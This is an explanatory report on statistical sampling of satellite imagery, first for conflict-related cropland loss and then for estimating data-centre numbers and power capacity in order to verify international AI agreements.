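Another team had reported a net loss of 71,400 hectares of well-cultivated land in Tigray's highlands. It counted pixels and gave no confidence interval, so it is unclear whether that result conflicts with the small net gain in the 799-point sample.

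### Ukraine and South Sudan

The Tigray team took much of its design from Skakun, Justice and colleagues (2019). *Satellite Data Reveal Cropland Losses in South-Eastern Ukraine Under Military Conflict* compared 2013 with 2018 in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, which cover about as much land as Tigray. An expert labelled 831 randomly chosen pixels of 30 by 30 metres in the same four change strata.

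Their ± figures are one standard error, like those for the sunflower estimate by Qadir and colleagues, so they need to be roughly doubled for comparison with Tigray's. In the parts of Donetsk outside government control, net cropland loss was 97,500 ± 17,600 hectares (about ±34,000 as a 95% margin), a quarter of the area's cropland. Within 7 kilometres of the front line, the net loss was 46%.

This map also marked far too much land as lost. It caught nearly all the real loss, but its user's accuracy was only 40%, so a pixel count would have reported about two and a half times the estimated area. The results were still much more certain than in Tigray, mainly because loss covered nearly 5% of the two regions, compared with less than 1% of Tigray. The method was not precise enough for smaller changes. In government-held Luhansk, cropland seemed to have grown by 31,200 ± 16,100 hectares, which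 Skakun and colleagues considered too uncertain to draw a conclusion from.

Unlike in Tigray, they could also compare their estimate for the year before the war with official statistics. Their estimate was 2.2% higher in Donetsk and 8.0% higher in Luhansk. Sampling error can explain the difference in Donetsk, but the difference in Luhansk is nearly three standard errors. The team points out that official figures usually understate cropland because farmers under-report it. That is plausible, but the comparison alone can't show whether the official total or the image labels were wrong. A verifier whose estimate differs from a declared total would face the same uncertainty.

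For South Sudan, a team led by Victor Olsen mapped farmland that people had abandoned between 2016 and 2018. Kerner and colleagues quote its result as a 16% fall in cultivation and list the study among those that use similar statistical techniques, which suggests a checked sample. They give no interval for the 16%, so its uncertainty can't be compared with the margins for Tigray or Ukraine. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Satellite images reveal a nexus between war, cropland abandonment and food insecurity* (2022), the team then used a statistical model to separate the effect of fighting from that of climate, population density and distance to settlements, which neither an area estimate nor a map can do.

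The six-country African study by Adebayo and colleagues also belongs with the sample-based work, since it covers how to design a stratified sample around a map's accuracy. Anyone using its totals should first check whether the ± is one standard error or a 95% margin, because the Tigray and Ukraine papers use different conventions.

### Sudan without a checked sample

Since war broke out in Sudan in April 2023, several organisations have published estimates of its farmland that they made from satellite images, mostly by counting pixels or measuring changes in greenness, and the results are hard to reconcile.

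The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Cultivated cropland area extent in Sudan* reported that the cultivated area in July 2023 was 49% below the July average for the previous five years. The analysts counted farmland as cultivated if its plant growth, measured by satellite, passed a threshold chosen partly by eye. They did not report checking a random sample of locations or give a margin of error. Mercy Corps' *Remote Sensing to Monitor and Anticipate Impact of Conflict on Agriculture* found that vegetation in farming areas was generally high that month, probably because of good early rain. It measured average greenness, which it describes as a rough proxy for production. Rain also makes weeds grow, so both reports could describe the vegetation accurately while at least one is a poor guide to planting.

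FAO's *A Remote Sensing Assessment of Cultivated Cropland Area in the Sudan* estimated a 14.6% decline for the whole summer season of 2023 and a recovery to 6.4% above the pre-war average in 2024. Late planting may explain why the seasonal decline was so much smaller than the one in July. FAO's summary gives no uncertainty interval for either year.

The choice of measure also changed the estimated decline around Khartoum. *Impact of armed conflict on crop production in greater Khartoum, Sudan* (Sidahmed and Mohamed, 2025) found that between December 2022 and December 2024, cultivated area fell by 22% on a land-use map, while vegetated land fell by 36% on a greenness index. The paper gives no margin of error for either figure, and the figures alone don't show which is closer to what farmers planted.

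In the parts of Sudan that people could visit, researchers took photographs on the ground and harvested small plots. *Sorghum production in selected states of Sudan during the 2024/25 growing season* describes the crop map they built from this data. A Kerner Lab page outlines a study of Sudan for 2022 and 2023 by members of the Tigray team, but it lists no results.

### What made the method work

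Cropland covered more than a fifth of Tigray, so even a modest sample contained well over a hundred planted points. Loss covered just under 1% of the land and its estimate had a margin of error of 61%, a problem that gets worse for rarer classes. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) made error-adjusted estimates only for countries where tree crops cover more than 0.5% of the land. For the others, it multiplied the pixel count by 1.26, a ratio from its error-adjusted results. This assumes that the map's proportional error is the same everywhere, the kind of assumption that random sampling is supposed to make unnecessary. A region the size of Tigray would need about 250 square kilometres of data centres to reach the 0.5% cut-off.

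The Tigray team had images of the whole region. They could use the least cloudy view from each 30-day window over a full year, and radar works through cloud. Karjalainen, Branaman and Korobkova (2026), in a report for the charity World Vision, compared the greenness of Sudan's farmland in the rainy seasons of 2023 and 2025, but cloud hid 41% of the farmland. They found reduced vegetation on 38,918 square kilometres, or 13% of all farmland, and did not give an uncertainty interval. The share would be 54% if all the hidden farmland had also declined. Sampling the visible land could not narrow the range of 13% to 54% without assuming that the hidden land resembles it.

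Trained labellers could usually tell from satellite images whether a field was cropped, because teff and wheat go through a yearly cycle that can be followed from month to month. Weedy fallow was the main exception. Data centres have no such cycle, and may differ from other large buildings only in a few pieces of equipment on the roof.

None of these studies tested the method against someone trying to mislead the surveyors, as a government with an undeclared data centre might. Farmers had little reason to disguise their crops from a satellite, and they could hardly have done so across a million hectares. The labelling errors came from weeds and poor images, which don't change in response to how the survey is done.

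Finally, the analysts wanted to measure cultivated area, although hunger depends on harvests. In some parts of Tigray, armed forces reportedly looted or burned 90% of the main 2020 harvest, and an area estimate still counts those fields as cultivated. Area is an even less reliable guide for data centres, because agreements on AI would limit power or computing performance, and buildings with the same floor area can differ greatly in either.

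## Choosing what to count and where to sample

Suppose an analyst estimates how much land data centres occupy by checking 10,000 random points in a country of 9.6 million square kilometres, about the size of China. If the country has 10 gigawatts of data centres, packed as tightly as the Ajman site that FAS studied (100 megawatts per 0.1 square kilometres), they would cover about 10 square kilometres, roughly a millionth of the country. The chance that at least one point lands on them is about 1%.

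An analyst who found no data centres in the sample would learn very little about their total area. If data centres covered a share p of the land, all n points would miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper limit on p when none of the points hits a data centre. With 10,000 points, the limit is 0.03% of the country, or 2,880 square kilometres, which is 288 times the true area. Tyukavina and colleagues cite another formula that gives 2.3% rather than 3% after 100 checks without a hit, but that difference is trivial next to a factor of 288.

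A single hit would be just as unhelpful, because one data centre among 10,000 points implies 960 square kilometres of them, or 960 gigawatts at Ajman's density. The estimator is still unbiased, since an estimate of zero 99 times in 100 and of 960 gigawatts the other time averages about 10 gigawatts, but a verifier draws only one sample and so can't rely on that average.

Adding points does not solve the problem at any realistic budget. For a class that covers a share p of the land, the number of random points needed for a given standard error (SE) is

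n = p(1 − p) / SE²

Tyukavina and colleagues calculate that getting a standard error of a tenth of the estimate takes 100 points for a class covering half the land and 3,233 for a class covering 3%. A class covering a millionth of the land would need about 96 million.

### Buildings, campuses or blocks of land

The obvious remedy is to sample a unit larger than a pixel, such as a building or a campus, and the choice greatly affects the area being estimated. The eight computing buildings at the Abilene site cover about 0.36 square kilometres, which Epoch AI puts at 10% of the campus. The site has 824 megawatts of IT power. At the same power density, 10 gigawatts would take up about 4 square kilometres of buildings or 44 square kilometres of campus.

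Buildings are the most convenient unit. An analyst can start from a list of building outlines, a reviewer can judge one building at a time, and each building can have its own figure in megawatts. The main weakness is that the outlines come from past images, so the list may lack the newest buildings, where the newest chips are likely to be. A second weakness is that generators and cooling units often stand beside a building, and a substation may serve several, so reviewers have to look beyond the outline. The protocol by Tyukavina and colleagues allows this, provided analysts define in advance how much of the surroundings counts.

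Campuses fit the purpose of an agreement better, because a rule about a "site" usually means the whole complex. They are also what Epoch AI counts. But nobody can list a country's data-centre campuses without first finding them all, and then there would be no need for a sample. Analysts can instead draw buildings at random and examine the whole campus each one belongs to. A campus with eight buildings then has about eight times the chance of selection of a campus with one, so they must divide its megawatts by eight each time one of its buildings is drawn. They also need a rule for where a campus ends. Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same Ohio business park as Meta's Prometheus, and an image may not show which company owns which building.

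Square blocks of land, say one kilometre on a side, cover a country without gaps, and their boundaries stay the same when somebody revises the map. They include buildings missing from every list. But nearly all of them contain no data centre. If the 10 gigawatts were spread over 100 sites, each in its own block, only one block in 96,000 would contain a data centre. A random sample of 10,000 blocks would have about a 10% chance of including any of the sites, and sharp images of those blocks would cost $150,000 at the lowest price FAS quotes.

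Blocks are more useful for testing a list of buildings. Reviewers could examine a few hundred random blocks in built-up areas and count the large buildings missing from the list. If 4% of the large buildings in those blocks were missing, the verifier could estimate that roughly 4% of the country's large buildings had no chance of selection. This would be weak evidence about data centres, which may be newer than the average large building and therefore missing more often.

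### What a narrower frame leaves out

Data centres are rare, even among buildings. Restricting the sampling frame to large buildings near a high-capacity power supply removes houses, shops and most offices, so the same number of checks covers the remaining candidates much more densely.

The minimum building size is hard to set. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data in which 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A sampling frame that started at 18,500 square metres would be shorter, but it would leave out a 10-megawatt facility that fits in 2,000 square metres. Lowering the limit to 2,000 would include that facility, along with many supermarkets and workshops. A row of cooling towers on a small building would be stronger evidence of a data centre than on a large one, because few small buildings have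 any.

Even a very low minimum size would miss the smallest data centres, because they are rooms inside buildings used for something else. The Institute for Progress cites an American government survey that found data centres in 97,000 buildings in 2012. These data centres were typically about 2,000 square feet (190 square metres) and on average took up 2% of the building. Few such rooms could hold much AI hardware, so a verifier could reasonably exclude them, but should then state that the published total covers only data centres above a given size.

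Proximity to power is a good guide to where large data centres are, because almost all of them eventually connect to the grid through a nearby substation. But some start up on their own gas turbines before the connection is ready, and these may be the newest and fastest-growing sites. Substations can also be hard to see. Epoch AI notes that in China they are often inside a rectangular building, and FAS found some indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. A sampling frame built from visible substations would therefore be less complete in some countries than in others, which would matter in an agreement that compares countries.

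A safer approach is for the verifier to keep buildings far from a power supply in the sampling frame as a separate stratum and sample them at a low rate. The interval will be wide, but it will include the possibility that some of these buildings are data centres. Excluding them would give a narrower interval only because the estimate would cover fewer buildings.

### An illustrative design with 200,000 buildings

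The numbers below are invented, but their proportions are plausible for a large country. A sampling frame contains 200,000 large buildings. A classifier flags 1,500 of them as likely data centres, and reviewers check random samples of the flagged and unflagged buildings.

| Stratum | Buildings | Checked | Real data centres found | Estimated number in the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 300 | 240 | 1,200 ± 68 |
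| Not flagged | 198,500 | 2,000 | 0 | 0, with an upper limit of about 298 |

In the flagged stratum, 240 of the 300 sampled buildings are real, so the estimate is 80% of the stratum's 1,500 buildings, or 1,200. The ± is a 95% margin from the usual formula. It is slightly too wide because the formula assumes the sample is a tiny part of the stratum, and here it is a fifth. Allowing for that reduces the margin to ±61.

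The unflagged buildings are a much bigger source of uncertainty. If 2,000 checks find no data centres, 3/n gives an upper limit of 0.15%, or 298 of the 198,500 buildings. The usual formula would leave the national total at 1,200 ± 68, although the real number could be nearly 1,500 even if the estimate for the flagged buildings is exactly right. If the classifier had missed 100 data centres, 2,000 random checks would find none of them more than a third of the time.

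Cutting the limit from 298 to 60 would take nearly 10,000 checks without finding a data centre. The limit depends only on the number of unflagged buildings and the number of checks, so in a country with 50 data-centre buildings and the same stock of warehouses and factories, 2,000 such checks still could not rule out almost 300 more.

If reviewers found one data centre among the 2,000, it would stand for 99 buildings. The estimate would rise to about 1,300 and its standard error would triple, from 35 to about 105.

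### Where to put the checks

The best division of a fixed number of checks depends on what the verifier wants to know. Stehman (2012), in *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling*, compared designs for a two-class map in which one class is rare. Equal samples from each stratum work well for measuring user's accuracy. For estimating the area of the rare class, Stehman preferred Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum a number of checks proportional to

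Nₕ × √( pₕ(1 − pₕ) )

where Nₕ is the number of units in stratum h and pₕ is the share of them that belong to the class.

For the flagged buildings this comes to 1,500 × 0.4, or 600. For the unflagged buildings it depends on how many data centres the classifier missed, which the verifier is trying to find out. If it missed about 100, the figure is roughly 4,400, and the best split of 2,300 checks is 274 flagged and 2,026 unflagged, close to the design in the table. If it missed only 20, about 530 of the checks should go to flagged buildings. An equal split would be a poor choice in either case, because it would measure the classifier's false alarms very precisely but raise the limit on missed data centres to 518.

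Analysts can estimate the shares with a pilot sample of perhaps 50 units per stratum. If the pilot finds no data centres in a stratum, the formula assigns no further checks to that stratum. Tyukavina and colleagues advise replacing the zero share with a small guess such as 0.0001, so that the sample remains a probability sample.

Reviewers should also keep a sampled building when its neighbour is already in the sample, even if two halls on one campus seem to give the same information twice. The estimator does not require sampled units to be far apart, and dropping some makes the chances of selection very hard to work out.

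### A stratum for likely omissions

A missed data centre in the unflagged stratum carries as much weight in the estimate as a missed clearing does in a huge stratum of mapped forest. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates*, point out that such errors can leave a country without valid evidence that deforestation has fallen, and so without the payments that depend on that evidence. They propose splitting the large stratum so that most omissions fall into a small part of it.

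Tyukavina and colleagues give an example from Nepal, with six strata and 100 checked pixels in each. One stratum is a one-pixel-wide strip around mapped forest loss or gain. Five of its 100 checked pixels were missed losses, compared with zero to two in each of the three large stable strata. The strip covers under 7% of the country, so each of those five pixels has little weight in the estimate. But a single missed loss in the largest stratum, land mapped as permanently without forest, accounted for 16% of the estimated national loss and nearly three-fifths of its variance.

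For data centres, the equivalent stratum would contain unflagged buildings near known sites. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, and they include all 120 data centres that the classifier missed. If reviewers spread 3,000 checks over all 198,500 unflagged buildings, the standard error of the estimated number of missed data centres would be about 89. If they put 1,000 of the checks into the 10,000 nearby buildings and 2,000 into the rest, the standard error would be about 34.

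However, the upper limit for the other buildings hardly improves. It is still 283 after 2,000 checks find no data centres among the remaining 188,500 buildings. Using a separate stratum near known sites makes the estimate of nearby omissions more precise, but barely reduces the uncertainty about data centres elsewhere.

It is also less certain that missed data centres would cluster near mapped ones. Maps miss forest clearings near other clearings largely because pixels at the edge mix forest and cleared land, a problem with no parallel for buildings. Data centres do cluster where power and fibre are available, and Epoch AI has found new sites while examining others. But its analysts were already looking closely at those areas, so they would have found more there even if data centres were no more common than elsewhere. A pilot sample from both strata would test the assumption. Buildings that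 the classifier scored just below its cut-off could also go into the suspicious stratum, wherever they are.

### How many data centres there are

Planning a sample requires a rough idea of how many data centres exist and how large they are. The most detailed published breakdown by size comes from *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, July 2023), which added up the numbers that big technology companies report and compared the result with the industry's total power use. Its ranges are 70% confidence intervals, and its sizes include cooling and other overheads. Pilz and Heim covered every kind of data centre because few sites served AI alone, and they thought that only a small fraction of the larger ones housed a considerable AI cluster.

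Newer counts differ in which sites they include. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* includes both leased and owned sites, while ABI Research counts the hyperscale sites of cloud companies. Neither separates AI from other computing.

| Source | Date | What it counts worldwide | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Heim | July 2023 | Data centres above 100 megawatts | 140 (110 to 225) |
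| Pilz and Heim | July 2023 | Data centres of 10 to 100 megawatts | 400 (225 to 1,100) |
| Pilz and Heim | July 2023 | All data centres above 0.1 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| Synergy Research Group | End of 2025 | Large data centres run by hyperscale companies | 1,360 |
| ABI Research | 2025 | Hyperscale data centres | 567 |
| Epoch AI | Late November 2026 | AI data centres in its inventory | 99 |

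The two figures for hyperscale sites in 2025 differ by a factor of 2.4, probably more because of different definitions than mistakes in counting. Totals that include small sites are no more consistent. Pilz and Heim quote two counts of rented facilities, one from a directory and one from a market researcher. If rented facilities are 40% of all data centres, the directory's count implies a worldwide total of about 5,500 and the market researcher's implies 21,000. Pilz and Heim suspect that all such lists miss many company-owned sites and many sites in China.

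Pilz and Heim's counts are more than three years old, and the industry has changed a great deal since. In 2023 a typical new data centre had about 20 megawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) mostly covers sites that began operating in 2024 or later, so Pilz and Heim cannot have counted most of them. A verifier could still use the 2023 figures to choose a sample size, but should not judge the result against them.

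The figures help show how difficult a national survey would be. Pilz and Heim estimate that about a third of all data centres are in the United States. If the same share held for data centres above 10 megawatts, the United States had about 180 of these in 2023. With several buildings each, they could account for the 1,200 buildings in the illustrative design. Most other countries would have far fewer, so the limit of 298 missed buildings could exceed the number that actually exist.

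### Counting megawatts instead of buildings

A few sites have much of the IT power that an agreement might limit. The five largest of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's inventory have 4,419 megawatts, or 28% of the total. Colossus 2 alone has 8%, while some sites have less than 50 megawatts.

This makes a simple random sample unreliable even when the list of sites is complete. Suppose a verifier drew 20 of the 99 sites at random, measured their power exactly and multiplied the sum by 99/20. Colossus 2 would add about 6,200 megawatts to the estimate, or 39% of the true total, if it were in the sample, and nothing otherwise. Assuming a standard deviation of 100 megawatts among the 94 smaller sites, the standard error of the estimated total would be about 4,000 megawatts, a quarter of the true total.

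Examining every very large site would reduce the sampling error. If the verifier measured the five largest sites and drew the other 15 from the remaining 94, the standard error would fall to about 2,200 megawatts for the same amount of work. The five largest would each have a weight of one, so they would add no sampling error, although their measured power could still be wrong.

A verifier could examine every known or suspected data centre above 100 megawatts in a country and randomly sample the rest. This is practical because there are few sites that large, about 140 worldwide by the 2023 count. An inventory such as Epoch AI's would then be useful as a separate stratum.

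The list of the largest sites needs to be current. In early November 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. By the end of the month, it put Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts. That 300-megawatt increase is more than most sites in the inventory could each contribute. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

To account for unknown sites, the verifier can give larger buildings a higher chance of selection and reduce their weight in the estimate to match. This helps to the extent that larger buildings have more power capacity, but floor area is only a rough guide to capacity.

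The verifier must decide which sites to examine in full before drawing the sample. Suppose one of the 2,000 unflagged buildings in the illustrative design were a hall like those at Abilene, with about 103 megawatts. At a weight of 99, it would add 10 gigawatts to the national total. Moving it to the fully examined group after the draw and counting it once would bias the total downwards, because it was drawn to represent 98 other buildings that nobody has checked. A thorough search for large sites before the draw makes it less likely that one will turn up in the sample.

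## Recognising data centres in images and checking the labels

The calculations so far depend on reviewers being able to tell a data centre from any other large building, but many warehouses have the same flat, pale roof.

### Cooling units, generators and a substation

Epoch AI looks for external cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish modern AI data centres from warehouses and factories. The table draws on descriptions from Epoch AI and FAS.

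| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 cm | Cooling towers of other large buildings |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of long boxes with many small fans | 50 cm for the boxes, 30 cm or finer for the fans | Chillers at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes beside the hall, without fans | 50 cm | Shipping containers, or chillers whose fans are too blurred to see |
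| Substation | Open grey lot with transformers and thin steel frames | 50 cm | A substation that serves a neighbouring site |

None of these features is enough alone to identify a data centre. Hospitals also have chillers and generators, and a factory may have its own substation. FAS suggests that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

Sharper images don't help with the smallest sites, because their cooling equipment looks like that of ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the equipment changes with size. A 10-megawatt site typically has tall cooling towers on the ground, which are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 1-megawatt site would use air-cooled chillers instead. Central chillers serve only 3% of American commercial buildings, but these hold 19% of the floor space, so a chiller beside a fairly large building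 is not unusual. A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container, with outdoor units like those of ordinary air conditioning.

Reviewers can also look at a site too early. Builders install the cooling units and substation after the roof and walls, so for part of its construction a data centre looks like an empty warehouse. Even a fully equipped building may not be running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50-megawatt building at a site called Vineland with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units were on the roof, but thermal images from a drone showed that they were uniformly cold. This is only one example, and SynMax sells this kind of monitoring.

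Thermal images from orbit might help reviewers classify doubtful buildings. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images at resolutions up to 3.5 metres. FAS lists using thermal images to study data centres as a topic for future research.

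### Designs that do not fit the pattern

Companies cool their data centres in different ways. Google's site in Omaha has cooling towers with fans 5.5 metres across, while the Abilene site has rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 small fans each. The first Colossus site has both. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely, but reviewers who look for fans would still miss existing buildings that use it.

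Analysts can get round this if they know a company's designs. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the area and found a large patch of cleared land with new buildings on it. They confirmed the site by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. This comparison would not have worked for a company with no confirmed sites, or for a government programme with its own architects.

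Differences between countries are harder to allow for, because most of the known examples are American. FAS drew its descriptions mainly from American sites and calls them guidelines, not strict rules. In China and the Gulf, substations are often indoors and may look like just another plain rectangular building, perhaps with cables coming out of it. A classifier trained on American sites could learn to treat an open grey lot full of transformers as a sign of a data centre, and give a lower score to every site without such a lot.

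Suppose two countries each have 1,000 data-centre buildings, and a classifier finds 95% of them in one and 70% in the other. Counting its detections would give 950 and 700, so the second country would appear to have about a quarter fewer. Checking a sample of buildings in each country would remove this bias, but the estimate would still be less precise for the second country. If 2,000 of the 198,500 unflagged buildings were checked in each country, as in the illustrative design, the standard error of the estimated number of missed data centres would be about 70 in the first country and 170 in the second.

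Research on other objects shows that general-purpose models that describe pictures in words can mislabel aerial images. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), which deals with finding cars in places the detector has not seen before, also tested such models. When one of them, BLIP2, reported cars in images from New Zealand, it was right only 14% of the time. It found 52% of the Utah images that contained cars. BLIP2 dates from 2023 and newer models may do far better, but a verifier would have to test them on data centres in the country concerned.

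### Automated detection so far

In 2026, FAS called automated detection mainly conceptual, on the grounds that a model would need a lot of training imagery and that data centres are hard to distinguish systematically from other industrial buildings.

At least one classifier already existed, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier*, published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 10-megawatt detection limit based on this analysis alone. They report that the classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the misses was a small university cluster.

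They don't report how many larger sites were in the test, so it is unclear how much the perfect score means. By the 3/n rule, a perfect score on 20 sites is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 15%, compared with 3% for 100 sites. Four small sites are too few to establish a size limit, though the result fits what is known about cooling equipment.

The account also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters more for a class this rare. With 1,200 data centres among 200,000 large buildings, suppose a classifier found every data centre. Only 38% of the buildings it flagged would be data centres if it wrongly flagged 1% of the others, compared with 86% if it wrongly flagged 0.1%. Testing it on a few hundred buildings that aren't data centres would hardly be enough to distinguish between these two false-alarm rates.

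Detectors for single pieces of equipment are more developed. Health officials look for cooling towers during outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease, because badly maintained towers can spread it. The Utah Geospatial Resource Center (2023) scanned aerial images of the state with TowerScout, a pre-trained detector. Esri's *Introduction to the model* describes a ready-made cooling-tower detector for high-resolution American imagery. Either could help select candidate sites, but many buildings with cooling towers are not data centres, and a search for towers would miss sites such as Abilene that use air-cooled chillers.

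A purpose-built detector would take a lot of work to develop, as mapping projects for other energy infrastructure show. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines worldwide, using examples that volunteers had marked in OpenStreetMap. It added a separate model to filter out false positives, and notes that such filtering takes substantial labour. Solar panels look much more alike than data centres do, and there are many more examples of them to learn from.

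### AI or ordinary computing

Even a perfect detector of data centres would not show which ones run AI. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to reveal this. The specialised chips are indoors, so researchers have turned to documents.

The most detailed attempt is by Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres of all kinds from nearly 15,000 web pages. They looked for direct evidence of AI hardware, AI workloads or purpose-built infrastructure, and found enough at 181 of 451 candidates. They did not assume the remaining data centres were free of AI, because the operators may simply have disclosed little.

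To classify more sites, they trained a model on infrastructure records, including power capacity, power per server rack, type of cooling and size. They then used the model to derive rules that pick out sites resembling the confirmed ones, and tested the rules on companies left out of the training data. They measured success by enrichment, which is the share of selected sites with known AI evidence divided by the same share for the whole test group. An enrichment of 5 could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, so enrichment alone doesn't show what share of the selected sites are AI-oriented.

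Each borderline site also gets a weight between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues reran the classification 5,000 times with random disturbances, and the weight is the fraction of runs in which the site joined the AI group. It measures how stable the classification is, but a stable classification can still be wrong. Xie and colleagues state that the weight is neither a fully calibrated probability that a site is AI-oriented nor the share of its electricity that AI uses. To calibrate it, someone would have to take a random sample of sites with weights near 0.7, for example, and find out whether about 70% of them were AI-oriented.

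The published totals depend on these weights. The paper estimates that AI-oriented data centres used 57.2 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, with a range of 54.8 to 59.1. That range covers uncertainty about power use and construction, but not about which sites belong in the AI group, so it understates the uncertainty in the total.

Other work relies on text or commercial labels. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to identify AI sites from company reports, policy documents and news, and maps them with estimated "probabilities of siting". These probabilities also need checking against known sites before anyone treats them as frequencies. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) uses a database from the company Aterio, which labels data centres by their main use. The paper counts an electricity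 utility as affected if its territory contains at least one AI data centre, so one wrong label can change a utility's status.

A verifier could avoid the problem by publishing a total for all data centres as an upper limit on AI capacity, but the limit would be loose. Xie and colleagues project that identified AI-oriented sites will make up 29% of the world's observed data-centre power capacity in 2030, so the limit would be more than three times the AI figure.

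### Why a confidence score cannot replace a checked sample

A classifier is unverified if nobody has measured its error rates on a random sample from the region where it is used. Most classifiers give each building a score, such as 0.9 for "data centre". A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance only if the classifier is calibrated for that region, meaning that about 90% of the buildings there with that score are data centres.

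A classifier's scores can become miscalibrated when data centres are rarer than they were in the training images. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of data centres and other buildings, and nine in ten of the training buildings with a score of 0.9 were data centres. In a country where only one building in 100 is a data centre, other buildings are 99 times as common, so for every nine data centres with that score there will be 99 other buildings. The chance that a building with a score of 0.9 is a data centre is then 9 in 108, or about 8%.

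An analyst who knew how common data centres were could correct the scores for this, but the survey is meant to find that out. The correction would also fail if data centres in the new country looked different from those in the training images.

Small errors in low scores also add up. If the 198,500 unflagged buildings in the illustrative design had an average score of 0.005, adding up the scores would imply about 990 missed data centres. The real number could be 20 or 2,000, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Scores are still useful for dividing buildings into strata, or as the predictions in prediction-powered inference, because in both cases the checked sample corrects their errors.

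### When the reviewers are wrong

Reviewers also make mistakes, which the checked sample cannot reveal because the map is judged against the reviewers' own labels. Their reliability is measured by sensitivity, the share of data centres they label as data centres, and specificity, the share of other buildings they label as something else.

Suppose 1% of buildings are data centres, and reviewers have 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The share they label as data centres is

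0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0194

or 1.94%, nearly twice the true share. Among 200,000 buildings, they would correctly recognise 1,900 of the 2,000 data centres but also mislabel 1,980 of the others.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they survey a rare disease with an imperfect test. Their standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

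Here it gives 0.0094/0.94, or exactly 1%. But the correction works only if both rates are known, and a small error in specificity has a large effect. With an observed share of 1.94% and a sensitivity of 95%, the formula gives:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected share | Data centres among 200,000 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.52% | about 3,050 |
| 99% | 1.00% | 2,000 |
| 98.5% | 0.47% | about 940 |
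| 98% | −0.06% | impossible |

Sensitivity matters much less. Changing it from 95% to 90% only raises the corrected share from 1.00% to 1.06%.

Measuring these rates requires reviewers to label buildings whose use is already known from another source. About 100 known data centres would be enough to estimate sensitivity to within roughly 4 percentage points, an error that would change the total by less than 5%. Specificity requires far more buildings. Even with 500 buildings known not to be data centres, the corrected share would have a margin of error of about ±0.9 percentage points, almost as large as the share itself. Reducing that margin to ±0.1 percentage points would take about 42,000 such buildings.

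Investigating the buildings that reviewers label as data centres takes much less work. In the illustrative design, reviewers with 99% specificity would wrongly label about 20 of the 2,000 sampled unflagged buildings as data centres. Each sampled building represents 99 buildings, so these errors would add nearly 2,000 false data centres to a true total of about 1,200. If the verifier investigates each of these 20 cases and removes the mistakes, only the missed data centres need a statistical correction. This requires a reliable way to tell whether each building is a data centre.

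A second reviewer does not always catch the first one's mistakes. Both look at the same image and have learned the same signs, so they tend to be misled together, as labellers in Tigray could be by weedy fallow fields. If their mistakes were independent, they would both mislabel the same ordinary building only once in 10,000 times. In a well-known case from nuclear monitoring, experts misread a hotel in Iran that resembled a reactor. More reviewers with the same image and expectations might have agreed with them.

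Specialists in data centres have made similar mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts for one building. This was unrealistic for the building's size, and Epoch AI later learned what the equipment was. The mistake would have been much harder to notice if the figure had been plausible.

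### Where known answers come from

For American sites, the best public evidence is often the air-quality permit that data centres normally need for their diesel generators. The permit documents may include the number of generators, blueprints and the owner's name. Company statements can be just as specific. The developer Crusoe, for example, published the power capacity and number of GPUs at Abilene. Utilities sometimes publish useful information too, such as the Memphis utility's satellite image marking the locations of substations for the first Colossus site.

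Electricity records would be more systematic, since a data centre draws a large and nearly constant load. However, they can't always distinguish data centres from smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, which Koopmanschap and Barten point out have similar loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, the largest of them up to 500 megawatts. Records for individual sites are also hard to get, even in a country as open as the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) calls the collection of data on American data centres' electricity use insufficient for energy policy.

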